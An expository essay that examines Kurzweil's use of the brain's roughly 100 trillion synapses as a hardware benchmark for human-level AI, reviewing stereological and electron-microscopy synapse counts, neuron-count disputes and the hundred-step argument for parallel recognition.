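# The Brain's Hundred Trillion Synapses as a Benchmark for Machine Intelligence

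## Neurons, synapses and the argument for a hundred-trillion benchmark

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals, and roughly 100 trillion synapses, the contacts at which one neuron passes a signal to another. Both figures are widely quoted, for example in Gawrylewski's *The brain, solved* (*Scientific American*, September 2026). Since the early 1990s, some writers on artificial intelligence have treated the number of synapses as a threshold that machines must reach to match human intelligence. The best-known advocate of this synapse benchmark is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who developed speech-recognition systems in the 1980s and 1990s.

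### Neurons and artificial units

A neuron has three parts, as Caltech's *How Do Neurons Work and Change Over Time?* explains. The cell body keeps the cell alive, the dendrites that branch out from it receive most of the incoming signals, and a fiber called the axon carries the neuron's own signal away. The end of an axon meets another neuron's dendrite at a synapse, which the signal usually crosses chemically. The axon releases molecules called neurotransmitters, which act on receptors on the far side. This opens channels that let charged atoms through, changing the electric charge inside the receiving neuron. If the change reaches a certain threshold, that neuron sends a pulse down its own axon to the next synapse, where the process repeats.

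Neuroscientists call this pulse an action potential, or spike. It lasts 1 to 2 milliseconds and measures about 100 millivolts, according to the textbook *Neuronal Dynamics* by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues. The introductory chapter *Neural Networks in Cognitive Science* explains that a receiving cell usually needs several spikes within a short time to reach the threshold for firing its own. Some synapses push the cell toward the threshold and others push it away, so whether it fires depends on the sum of their effects.

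Synapses also differ in strength, meaning how much an arriving signal affects the receiving neuron, and their strength changes with use. Caltech gives the example of long-term potentiation, in which the receiving side of the synapse gains receptors, so signals have more effect. In long-term depression, it loses receptors and signals have less effect. These changes help shape learning and memory. Synapses connect the brain's neurons, and they are also usually thought to store what the brain has learned.

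An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that combines many simple units, loosely modeled on neurons. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds up the products and one more number, the bias. It applies a simple rule to the total to get its output.

Suppose a unit has three inputs, 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0, and that its weights are 0.8, −0.4 and 0.3. The weighted sum is

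(1.0 × 0.8) + (0.5 × −0.4) + (2.0 × 0.3) = 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.2

With a bias of −0.5, the total is 0.7. A common rule leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so this unit outputs 0.7, which other units take as one of their inputs. If the inputs stay the same and only the third weight changes, from 0.3 to −0.3, the weighted sum drops to zero. The bias then brings the total to −0.5, so the unit outputs 0.

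The three weights and the bias are the unit's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training runs the network on examples and repeatedly shifts the parameters in the direction that reduces its errors, a procedure called gradient descent. In *Hostages*, an essay on AI's effect on mathematics, the mathematician Mordecki (2026) says the largest current networks have about 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters. Most of these are weights, since a unit has one bias but may have thousands of inputs, each with its own weight.

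An input to an artificial neuron resembles a signal arriving at a biological one, a weight resembles the strength of a synapse, and a negative weight resembles a synapse that pushes the cell away from its firing threshold. The synapse benchmark uses this likeness to compare the number of weights in a model with the number of synapses in the brain.

### Powers of ten and FLOP/s

The numbers in this subject run from billions to tens of quadrillions, and their names are easy to confuse. Powers of ten are easier to tell apart, because the small raised figure gives the number of zeros after the 1. The last column of this table converts each number into a length of time to give a sense of how much they differ.

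| Power of ten | Name | That many seconds last about |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | one billion | 32 years |
| 10¹⁰ | ten billion | 320 years |
| 10¹¹ | one hundred billion | 3,200 years |
| 10¹² | one trillion | 32,000 years |
| 10¹³ | ten trillion | 320,000 years |
| 10¹⁴ | one hundred trillion | 3.2 million years |
| 10¹⁵ | one quadrillion | 32 million years |
| 10¹⁶ | ten quadrillion | 320 million years |

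Each row is ten times the one above it, a difference called an order of magnitude. Multiplying two powers of ten means adding their exponents, so 10¹¹ × 10³ = 10¹⁴.

Computing speed is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. People also use "FLOP" for a total of such operations. The three-input unit above needs three multiplications and three additions (two to combine the products and one for the bias), which makes 6 FLOP, or two for each weight. If the unit produced an output 200 times a second, it would need 1,200 FLOP/s, not counting the small amount of computation for the final rule.

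### Kurzweil's calculation

Kurzweil (1992) set out the calculation in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, a November column for the magazine *Library Journal*. He compared two routes to an intelligent decision, using chess as the example. A chess program of the time searched between one million and one billion positions for each move. A human master has time to consider a few dozen at most, but remembers about 50,000 situations and can recognize which of them best fits the board. Kurzweil called the program's method the recursive paradigm and the master's the neural net paradigm, in which networks of neurons reduce thousands of inputs to single judgments.

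Neurons are slow, by Kurzweil's reckoning a million times slower than electronic circuits. But "every neuron and every interneuronal connection is operating simultaneously", and from this the arithmetic follows:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections per neuron = 10¹⁴ connections

10¹⁴ connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

The 1,000 is an average. Kurzweil didn't explain how he arrived at the 200, but presumably it stands for the rate at which a connection can process signals. In the column, he also made no distinction between connections and synapses, and he estimated the brain's memory at 10¹⁴ analog values (quantities that vary smoothly, unlike digital ones and zeros) held at the synapses. His benchmark combines this memory with a speed of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He calculated that the Ricoh RN100, a specialized neural computer that could process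 128 million connections a second, was about 150 million times slower than the brain. He then used the two totals and the pace at which computers were improving to predict the years in which machines would catch up.

Kurzweil used the same figures again in chapter 6 of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), with more emphasis on what he thought they explained. He presented the brain's hundred trillion simultaneous calculations as one key to the strength of human thinking. He argued that the brain is very good at problems that suit massive parallelism, especially pattern recognition, but only moderately good at problems that require long chains of sequential steps, because its circuits are so slow.

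Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, called the estimate "conservatively high" and accepted that others had published higher and lower ones. He argued that even an error of several orders of magnitude would shift his predictions by relatively few years, because computing power was growing exponentially. If power doubles every year, as he believed it then did, a tenfold error shifts a prediction by a little over three years.

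Kurzweil later lowered his estimate of the speed. *A conversation on creating a mind* (Kurzweil, 2022), a question-and-answer text whose contents date from about 2012, puts it at roughly 10¹⁴ calculations per second, with a range up to 10¹⁶ to be safe, and puts the memory at only about 20 billion bytes. Unlike the earlier figures, these are estimates of what a computer would need to perform as well as a person, whether or not it copies the brain connection by connection. The number 10¹⁴ appears in both versions, but in 1992 it was a number of connections, and in the later text it is a number of calculations per second.

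### The argument in five premises

Kurzweil never laid the argument out step by step, but the version of the 1990s rests on five premises.

1. The human brain has about 10¹⁴ connections.
2. All of these connections compute at once.
3. This parallelism explains the human ability to recognize patterns.
4. One connection is equivalent to one stored value, and to one calculation for each signal that crosses it.
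5. A machine with equal numbers has the hardware for human-level intelligence.

The number of connections is an empirical matter, and 10¹⁴ is the low end of the range Mordecki quotes, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Kurzweil can multiply the full number by 200 because he treats the connections as operating simultaneously. If only a fraction of them were active in a given second, the total would be proportionally smaller. In *The Singularity*, a talk for the website Edge, Kurzweil described the brain as having "a hundred trillion things going on at the same time", and said that this makes up for the slowness of its chemistry.

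In this argument, the total number of connections matters because the brain uses them to recognize patterns. A large number of simultaneous events is not enough to indicate intelligence, since a glass of water has them too. In the Edge talk, Kurzweil called pattern recognition "the fundamental capability of the human brain" and argued that people depend on it because they cannot think fast enough to analyze most situations by logic. If recognition is the core of human intelligence, and if parallel connections make it possible, then the number of connections starts to look like a measure of what AI researchers want to build.

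The fourth premise extends the argument from brains to machines. An engineer needs it to turn the anatomical count of 10¹⁴ synapses into a hardware specification, with memory for 10¹⁴ values and circuits that can carry out 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Kurzweil counted "calculations", not FLOP. If each calculation is a multiplication and an addition, as it would be for each weight of the artificial unit described earlier, the speed is 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

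The last premise concerns only hardware. Kurzweil warned as early as the 1992 column that speed and memory "will not automatically result in human-level intelligence", even in a massively parallel machine. He thought the organization of these resources was at least as important as their quantity, and pointed out that the machine would also have to learn, as people do for a couple of decades. By 2001 he was calling hardware capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for intelligence, which also required what he called the software of intelligence. Without that software, he told Edge, a machine would be only "an extremely fast calculator". He expected to get much of it by scanning the brain and copying its methods. That would be a large job, because the brain, as he wrote in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, "is not one big neural net" but hundreds of regions that differ in their types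 of neuron, their signaling and their patterns of connection.

Kurzweil mostly looked ahead to when machines would pass the benchmark and hardware would no longer be the obstacle. But if the capacity is necessary, a machine that falls short of it cannot match a human being, however good its software, so the benchmark can also be used to argue that present machines are too small.

Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Foundation Models*, use it in this second way. They are physicists and engineers who propose building trained neural networks directly into the structure of a material, such as a block of patterned glass, to make far larger networks practical to run. One reason they want larger networks is what they call "the biology counting argument". The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, about a hundred times the 10¹² or so parameters in today's largest models, and biological neurons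 behave in more complex ways than artificial units do. Wright and colleagues therefore think it reasonable to suppose that human-level intelligence may take 10¹⁵ parameters, or perhaps even 10¹⁸ or 10²¹, although they say they do not know whether future AI will need models of that size. Their argument compares synapses only with parameters and leaves out calculations per second. They also allow at least ten parameters for each synapse, whereas Kurzweil allowed one stored value for each connection.

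## How the brain's synapses are counted

Anatomists estimate the number of synapses in the brain by counting a tiny sample and multiplying, because nobody could count them all. They use stereology, a method of estimating how many objects a solid contains by counting them in randomly placed thin sections. The best human data cover only the neocortex, the layered sheet of gray matter that makes up most of the brain's wrinkled outer surface. The figure of about 10¹⁴ synapses for the whole brain therefore combines a measurement in the neocortex with a much rougher estimate for the other regions.

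### Sampling the neocortex

Much of what people quote about human synapses goes back to one Danish project. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (Tang, Nyengaard and colleagues, 2001) reported an average of 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex of five young men. *Stereology of Neuronal Connections* (Tang, Nyengaard and colleagues, 2003) described the method in detail and reported an average of 165 trillion for five male brains, evidently the same ones.

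The men were 21.8 years old on average and had no record of neurological or psychiatric illness. Their brains went into fixative, which halts decay, within two and a half days of death. To see whether synapses disappear during such a delay, the group left the brains of a dog, a cow and three pigs unfixed for two days under similar conditions. The density of synapses fell by 3.9%, too little to distinguish from chance.

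The calculation needs the volume of the neocortex and the number of synapses in each unit of that volume. For the volume, the researchers chose the left or right hemisphere at random, set it in agar and cut it into slices about 7 millimeters thick. They laid a transparent grid of points over each slice and counted the points that landed on cortex. Each point stands for a fixed area, so

volume = slice thickness × area per point × number of points

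Suppose each point represents half a square centimeter. If 843 points land on cortex, the hemisphere contains 0.7 × 0.5 × 843 = 295 cubic centimeters of cortex, and two such hemispheres contain 590. The average for the five men was also 590 cubic centimeters.

To estimate synapse density, the group took every second slice and cut two small blocks from random positions in each of the four main regions of the neocortex (frontal, parietal, temporal and occipital), or eight blocks per brain. Earlier researchers had often chosen a typical-looking region or the sections where synapses showed up best, but results from such tissue apply only to that tissue. When every part of the neocortex has the same chance of being selected, the average of repeated estimates approaches the true value.

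The researchers then stained the blocks with phosphotungstic acid, which makes synapses stand out, embedded them in resin and shaved them into sections 50 to 90 nanometers thick. (A nanometer is a millionth of a millimeter.) To measure a section's thickness, they looked for tiny folds in it. The narrowest fold is the section doubled over on itself, so the section is half as thick as the fold is wide. Finally, they photographed the same spots in neighboring sections with an electron microscope.

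### The disector

A single section gives a biased sample of synapses, because a tall synapse passes through more sections than a short one. If one synapse in a stack of 100 sections runs through sections 10 to 13 and another lies within section 40, a randomly chosen section has a 4 in 100 chance of hitting the tall synapse and a 1 in 100 chance of hitting the short one. Looking at more sections makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

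The disector, a method that Sterio published in 1984, uses two adjacent sections and counts a synapse only if it appears in the first and is missing from the second. The tall synapse meets this rule once, at sections 13 and 14, and the short one meets it once, at sections 40 and 41. Both are equally likely to be selected, and the observer needs no assumptions about the size, shape or orientation of synapses.

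Tang and colleagues compared each pair of sections in both directions, which doubled the yield from the same photographs. They looked for the postsynaptic density, a dark thickening on the receiving side of a synapse, and ignored densities that touched certain edges of the counting frame so that synapses on the border would not inflate the total. Some synapses have gaps that make them look like two patches in one section. When the neighboring section showed the patches joined, the researchers subtracted one from the count. They saw an average of 525 synapse cross-sections per brain, from which they counted an average of 288 synapses under these rules.

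The density is the count divided by the volume searched, which is the area of the frame times the thickness of the sections. The density had to be corrected because processing had shrunk the blocks, packing the same synapses into less space. The group compared the blocks' cross-sections before and after processing and calculated that they had lost an average of 22% of their volume. Correcting for this lowered the density from about 0.36 to 0.28 synapses per cubic micrometer.

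### 165 trillion from 1,440 synapses

A cubic centimeter contains 10¹² cubic micrometers, so the final sum is

0.28 synapses per cubic micrometer × 590 × 10¹² cubic micrometers ≈ 165 × 10¹² synapses

or 165 trillion. If the researchers had left out the shrinkage correction, they would have arrived at about 210 trillion. *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003), a review of stereological work, gives the total as approximately 150 trillion and notes that it changes with age.

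The results for the individual brains come from very small counts.

| Brain | Neocortex (cm³) | Synapses counted | Synapses per µm³ | Estimated total (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 621 | 358 | 0.29 | 183 |
| 2 | 532 | 276 | 0.24 | 130 |
| 3 | 657 | 328 | 0.26 | 172 |
| 4 | 545 | 268 | 0.27 | 145 |
| 5 | 594 | 210 | 0.32 | 193 |

The estimate is based on 1,440 counted synapses. In each brain, the group searched roughly 1,000 cubic micrometers of tissue, a cube with sides a hundredth of a millimeter long, and each counted synapse represents nearly 600 billion. The fifth brain has the highest estimated total, even though the group counted the fewest synapses in it. Its occipital region had an estimated 0.61 synapses per cubic micrometer, compared with 0.16 in the third brain. The group sampled only two blocks from each region, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

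The totals range from 130 to 193 trillion, but people's actual synapse counts probably vary less than that. Tang and colleagues (2001) found that differences between blocks were the main source of variation, and they attributed 66% of the total variance to the imprecision of the method. Averaging over five brains reduces this noise but not errors that all five share, such as synapses that failed to take the stain. Only a count by another method can check for those errors.

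### A cubic millimeter of cortex

Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues (2024) provided such a check in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*. Surgeons had removed a piece of temporal cortex from a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy deeper in the brain. The researchers cut the piece into 5,019 sections, photographed each one with an electron microscope and trained software to trace the cells and mark the synapses. The software found 149.9 million synapses in 1.05 cubic millimeters of tissue, about 100,000 times as many as the Danish group had counted.

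That is 143 million per cubic millimeter, or 0.14 per cubic micrometer. If the same density held throughout 590 cubic centimeters of neocortex, the total would be

143 million × 590,000 cubic millimeters ≈ 84 trillion

which is about half the stereological figure.

Software errors explain little of the gap. People who checked a selection of axons by hand found that the software had missed 11% of the excitatory synapses (those that push a cell toward firing) and 35% of the inhibitory ones, and that about 3% of its detections were false. Shapson-Coe and colleagues adjusted for these errors and arrived at 153 million synapses. Applying the miss rates directly gives about 180 million, but even that scales up to only 100 trillion.

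The choice of tissue probably matters more. The slab ran from the surface of the cortex into the white matter, which is mostly axons and contains few synapses, whereas the Danish blocks came from the cortex alone. White matter also contains few neurons, which may be why the slab had only about 16,000 per cubic millimeter. *Of mice and men*, a comparison of human and mouse neurons, gives about 25,700 for human temporal cortex. If white matter explains the whole difference, the density of synapses in the cortex itself would be about 0.23 per cubic micrometer, equivalent to 135 trillion.

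The shortage could also be specific to the patient. Pathologists judged the tissue normal under a light microscope, but the researchers could not exclude subtle effects of long-term epilepsy or of the drugs that treat it. In *Corpora amylacea and synaptic organization in the human brain*, Cano-Astorga, Merchan-Perez and DeFelipe (2026) compared temporal cortex from eight epilepsy patients, three of whom had corpora amylacea, round deposits that accumulate with age and disease. Synapse density was 0.33 to 0.41 per cubic micrometer in those three patients and 0.58 to 0.77 in the other five. The loss extended well beyond the deposits themselves. Nothing suggests that the woman in the earlier study had this condition, but two surgical samples from the same part of the brain can evidently differ by a factor of two.

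### Higher densities in other samples

Even the lower group in that comparison had more synapses per cubic micrometer than the Danish average of 0.28. Cano-Astorga and colleagues used a newer technique, in which an ion beam repeatedly shaves 20 nanometers off a block of tissue and an electron microscope photographs each fresh surface. Hundreds of these photographs form a small three-dimensional image in which the observer can follow each synapse from end to end.

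Plaza-Alonso, Cano-Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics*, applied it to the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus that helps form memories. They found an average of 0.41 synapses per cubic micrometer in 63 image stacks from the brains of three people after death. They also listed densities measured with the same technique elsewhere in the human cortex, which were between 0.44 and 0.49 in four neocortical areas and 0.54 to 0.76 in a fifth, at the tip of the temporal lobe.

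These studies measure synapse density only in the neuropil, the mesh of fine branches between the cell bodies and blood vessels, where nearly all the synapses are. Neuropil made up 86% to 96% of the entorhinal cortex, depending on the layer, so synapse density is slightly higher in the neuropil than in the cortex as a whole. The last column of this table assumes that neuropil fills 90% of the neocortex and that each sample is typical of the whole neocortex, although no small sample can be.

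| Source | Tissue | Synapses per µm³ | Scaled to 590 cm³ (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Random blocks across the neocortex, five men | 0.28 | 165 |
| Shapson-Coe and colleagues | One slab of temporal cortex with some white matter | 0.14 | 84 |
| Plaza-Alonso and colleagues | Entorhinal neuropil, three people | 0.41 | 220 |
| Plaza-Alonso and colleagues, earlier results | Neuropil of five neocortical areas | 0.44–0.76 | 230–400 |
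| Cano-Astorga and colleagues | Temporal neuropil, five patients without deposits | 0.58–0.77 | 310–410 |
| Cano-Astorga and colleagues | Temporal neuropil, three patients with deposits | 0.33–0.41 | 175–220 |

The older technique may miss some synapses. Earlier researchers using conventional electron microscopy measured 0.32 and 0.27 in two layers of the entorhinal cortex, about 30% below the newer figures, although other differences between the studies could explain part of that. But the newer samples come from only a few areas, and several of them from a single layer. Only the Danish group sampled the entire neocortex at random, so their 165 trillion is still the best single estimate for it, though most of the three-dimensional work suggests that the true number is higher.

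### The 86 billion neurons

Many writers instead estimate the total by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron. The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from a group led by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, which in 2009 published counts made with a technique called the isotropic fractionator. *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons*, a study that used the technique on fish, describes the procedure. Researchers grind fixed brain tissue in a detergent solution that dissolves the cells but leaves their nuclei intact. The nuclei are then spread evenly through the liquid, so counting those in a few drops is enough to estimate the total. Each cell should have exactly one nucleus, so this is also the number of cells. Researchers then use an antibody to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of neurons, to determine what fraction of the cells were neurons.

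Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, accepted the technique, apart from a warning that some types of neuron lack NeuN, and objected to the statistics. The 2009 paper covered four men, aged 50 to 71, with an average of 86.1 billion neurons and a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. Four values say little about the average of a whole population. The usual 95% confidence interval is the sample average plus or minus t × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of brains and t is a factor that grows as n shrinks. For four brains t is 3.182, which gives

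86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1/√4 ≈ 86 ± 13 billion

or 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count that Goriely could find covered five women aged 71 to 84 and gives an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The two intervals barely touch, and Goriely found no convincing explanation in the differences of sex, age or brain weight.

The second count came from the group of Roberto Lent, who had developed the fractionator with Herculano-Houzel. In *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, Lent (2025) defended the established figure, citing the difficulty of studying human brains after death, but also advised caution in using such estimates. The dispute does not affect the estimate of 165 trillion synapses, because the Danish group multiplied a density by a volume, without using a neuron count. Goriely's formula does apply to the group's five totals, however, and puts the average for the neocortex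 of young men between about 130 and 200 trillion, before any allowance for errors in the method.

The older figure of 100 billion neurons is not based on such data. Estimates ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to 1 trillion in 1981, then settled around 1991 on 100 billion, which Goriely says appeared in the literature "like mushrooms after a heavy rain". Kurzweil's column came out the following year. In BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?*, Herculano-Houzel recalls asking prominent neuroscientists whether they knew who had counted 100 billion.

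### From the neocortex to the whole brain

Most of the brain's neurons lie outside the neocortex. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, puts 16 billion of the 86 billion in the cerebral cortex, which is nearly all neocortex. Figures collected in *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) put about 69 billion in the cerebellum, the densely folded structure at the back of the brain. The brainstem and other deep structures contain the remaining 0.7 billion or so.

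The cerebellum has far fewer synapses than its number of neurons would suggest. Nearly all of its neurons are tiny granule cells, which receive only a few synapses each. At five per cell, the 69 billion granule cells would receive about 0.35 trillion synapses, or 0.2% of the neocortical total. Their axons also form synapses with other cells, including the large Purkinje cells, which can have up to 200,000 synapses each. No one appears to have counted the synapses of a whole human cerebellum.

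AI Impacts, a project that studies the likely course of AI, estimates in *Scale of the Human Brain* that the whole brain has 180 to 320 trillion synapses. It starts with 140 trillion in the neocortex, based on 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each. The project knew of no convincing synapse densities for the rest of the brain, so it used the neocortex's share of brain volume and its share of energy use as two proxies for its share of synapses. The neocortex makes up about 80% of the brain's volume, which implies a total roughly 1.3 times the neocortical figure, and uses 44% of the brain's energy, which implies 2.3 times.

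Both stand-ins have problems. The volume share relies on a neocortex of 1,006 cubic centimeters in a brain of 1,252, but Tang and colleagues measured a neocortex of 590. They also measured white matter in a separate group of women and found about 475 cubic centimeters in the younger ones. These volumes add up to 1,065, so the 1,006 figure almost certainly includes the white matter beneath the neocortex. The rest of the brain is then about 245 cubic centimeters, or 42% of the volume of the neocortical gray matter. If it had as many synapses per cubic centimeter as the neocortex, the whole brain would have 1.4 times the neocortical total.

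The rest of the brain probably has fewer synapses per unit of volume than the neocortex. Santuy, Tomás-Roca and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of the number of synapses in the hippocampus and brain-wide*, estimated densities across the mouse brain using mice with fluorescent labels on two proteins found at excitatory synapses. They used three-dimensional electron microscopy of part of the hippocampus to work out the ratio of synapses to fluorescent dots, then applied that ratio to more than a hundred regions. The neocortex and hippocampus were among the densest regions, while the brainstem, hypothalamus and cerebellum had low densities. The cerebellar cortex had 0.5 to 0.6 synapses per cubic micrometer, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 in the part of the neocortex that handles touch. These are minimum figures, since some synapses lack both proteins, and mice may not be a good guide to people.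 But if the rest of the human brain is also about a third as dense as the neocortex, the multiplier for scaling the neocortical count up to the whole brain falls to a little over 1.1.

The energy-based multiplier of 2.3 looks too high. It would mean that those 245 cubic centimeters hold more than 200 trillion synapses, at three times the density of the neocortex. Brain cells also spend energy on sending spikes and upkeep, so a region's share of energy use may not match its share of synapses. With a multiplier between 1.1 and 1.4, the Danish measurement implies about 190 to 230 trillion synapses for the whole brain.

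### One hundred billion times one thousand

Kurzweil's calculation, 10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections = 10¹⁴, comes within a factor of about two of that estimate. The agreement is partly luck, because his neuron count is somewhat too high and his average number of synapses per neuron is too low. Dividing 200 trillion synapses by 86 billion neurons gives about 2,300 per neuron.

Few neurons are close to that average, because it combines granule cells, which receive a handful of synapses, with neocortical neurons, for which Tang and colleagues calculated an average of 6,940. Kurzweil's 1,000 is also an average across very different cells, so nobody could obtain it by examining a typical one. Nowinski cites a leading neuroscience textbook for the same figures of 100 billion neurons, 100 trillion synapses and 1,000 synapses per neuron. Any two of these determine the third, so their consistency is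 no evidence that anyone measured them.

The neocortex's average number of synapses per neuron gives too high a total when applied to the whole brain. AI Impacts traced one example to Wikipedia, which in April 2015 gave each of the brain's 100 billion neurons an average of 7,000 synapses, or 700 trillion in total. The article cited there, published in *Neurology*, had applied the average only to the roughly 20 billion neurons of the neocortex, for a total of 140 trillion. Wikipedia had also applied it to tens of billions of granule cells, which made its total five times as large.

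The 140 trillion figure also derives from the Danish count, so it can't independently confirm it. The group calculated 6,940 synapses per neuron by dividing its synapse estimate by a neuron count from another study. Multiplying a rounded version of that ratio by a rounded number of neurons mostly recovers the original estimate, with some lost to rounding.

The average number of synapses per neuron varies between samples. It was about 9,300 in the cubic millimeter of temporal cortex. Nowinski quotes an estimate by DeFelipe of nearly 30,000, based on 158 neurons in narrow columns of cortex. The average for layer I was 100,000 because that layer contained only five neurons. Nowinski then uses 30,000 as a high case for the whole brain, which repeats the Wikipedia error on a larger scale. Estimates of 10¹⁵ synapses or more generally depend on a step like this, because none of the densities measured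 in human neocortex gives a total that high.

### Synapses, inputs and connected pairs

Nowinski also halves the product of neurons and synapses per neuron, reasoning that every synapse belongs to two cells. This is right only if "synapses per neuron" includes both the synapses a neuron receives and those it makes. Suppose three neurons form a ring with three synapses, one from A to B, one from B to C and one from C back to A. Each neuron then has two synapses, one received and one made, so the product is six and halving it gives the correct total. If only received synapses are counted, each neuron has one and the product is already three.

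Dividing all synapses by all neurons, as in the Danish figure of 6,940, counts each synapse once, just as counting only inputs does, so the average needs no halving. The textbook's average of 1,000 needs none either, because it equals 100 trillion synapses divided by 100 billion neurons. Nowinski nevertheless halves it and, using 86 billion neurons, gets 43 trillion synapses for the entire brain, about a quarter of what Tang and colleagues found in the neocortex alone.

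The word "connection" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either a synapse or a pair of neurons joined by synapses. Two neurons can share several synapses, so there are fewer connected pairs than synapses. Shapson-Coe and colleagues found that 96.5% of the connected pairs in their sample shared one synapse, 3% shared two and the rest shared three or more. By those figures, there are only about 4% fewer connected pairs than synapses.

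The true difference is probably larger, because the software often broke an axon into fragments and so recorded one strong connection as several weak ones. When the researchers corrected one neuron's axon by hand, they found it contacted 397 other cells. Of these, 72% received one synapse, 16% two, 7% three and 2% four, while one neighboring cell received 53. The average was roughly 1.6 synapses per partner. The researchers had chosen this neuron for its unusually strong connection, but if it were typical, 200 trillion synapses would join about 125 trillion pairs of neurons.

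### A range for the whole brain

In round numbers, the human brain has between 100 and 400 trillion synapses, and about 200 trillion is the best single estimate. The low estimate uses the synapse density of the cubic millimeter, without correcting for white matter, and adds a small allowance for the rest of the brain, which gives a little under 100 trillion. The high estimate uses the most common three-dimensional densities in the neocortex, 0.44 to 0.49 synapses per cubic micrometer. These give up to 260 trillion synapses in the neocortex, and about 370 trillion in the whole brain if the remaining tissue is equally dense.

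Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁴ is therefore the right order of magnitude but at the bottom of the range. Doubling it would double the hardware he called for and, at the pace of progress he assumed, delay the predicted crossing by one year.

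## Why massive parallelism is said to explain fast recognition

Besides the number of synapses, Kurzweil's benchmark depends on the premises that synapses work at the same time and that this parallelism explains why people are good at recognizing things. The reasoning behind both premises predates his 1992 column. In the 1980s, researchers building artificial neural networks pointed out that people recognize a picture in a fraction of a second, although neurons are too slow to complete a long series of steps in that time.

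### The hundred-step argument

The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made the argument in 1982, and Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, restated it briefly. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs. If each step has to wait for the result of the one before, and a step takes 5 milliseconds, there is time for

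500 milliseconds ÷ 5 milliseconds per step = 100 steps

The best AI programs for such tasks needed millions of steps, and they were much less general than people. Feldman and colleagues called the limit the hundred-step rule.

The rule limits serial depth, the number of steps that must follow one another. It does not limit the total amount of work. Suppose that naming a picture takes one million operations. If only 100 steps fit into the time, each step has to include an average of

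1,000,000 operations ÷ 100 steps = 10,000 operations

so thousands of units have to work at once. The more operations a task takes, the more units it needs, but the rule itself gives no number for either.

Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, used the rule to argue that the brain is not organized like a conventional computer, in which most of the hardware is memory that sits idle until a central processor accesses it. A brain built that way would be too slow by many orders of magnitude.

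The same timing limits how much information neurons can send one another. In a few hundred milliseconds, a neuron can send only a small number of spikes, which carry a few bits at most, so it cannot send another neuron a description of a face. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) Feldman and colleagues concluded that the important information must lie in the connections, which is why researchers called such models "connectionist". This is also a reason to count synapses as well as neurons when measuring a brain.

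Even 100 billion neurons are too few for some ways of dividing the work. Feldman considered a scheme that gives one neuron to every line between two points on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibers run from each eye to the brain, and with a million points the scheme would need about 10⁶ × 10⁶ = 10¹² neurons, ten times as many as he thought the brain had. Counting each pair of points only once halves the number, which is still too high.

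### How quickly people recognize a photograph

The half-second in Feldman's arithmetic includes the time people take to speak or press a button. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, left that time out by recording the brain's electrical response from the scalp while people looked at photographs they had never seen before. They flashed each photograph for 20 milliseconds and asked people to respond only if it contained an animal.

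About 150 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, the signal at the front of the head became more negative if the photograph contained no animal. The brain must have told the two kinds of picture apart by then, so Thorpe and colleagues concluded that the visual processing takes less than 150 milliseconds. People were right in 94% of cases on average, according to *Rapid gist perception of meaningful real-life scenes*.

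This leaves much less time than Feldman allowed. The number of steps that fit also depends on how long each step takes, as the table shows.

| Time available | 1 ms per step | 5 ms per step | 10 ms per step | 20 ms per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ms (naming a picture) | 500 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 150 ms (spotting an animal) | 150 | 30 | 15 | 7 |

A signal takes at least about a millisecond to cross a chemical synapse, so the first column is an extreme case. The anatomy of the visual system fits the lower numbers. Neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, respond best to simple features such as edges and colors. *Animal Detection in Natural Images* notes that neurons only a few synapses further on respond selectively to objects and even to particular faces.

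Practice does not seem to reduce the number of steps. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization* (2001), Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues trained people on one set of photographs for three weeks and then mixed these with new ones. People categorized the new scenes just as fast as the familiar ones. In an earlier study, *Ultra-rapid visual categorisation of natural scenes*, the same group found that monkeys and humans both spotted animals or food with 90% to 94% accuracy, and that the monkeys may have been faster. The researchers took this speed as a sign that recognition could depend mainly on a single forward pass, in which signals travel from the eyes through one stage after another without looping back.

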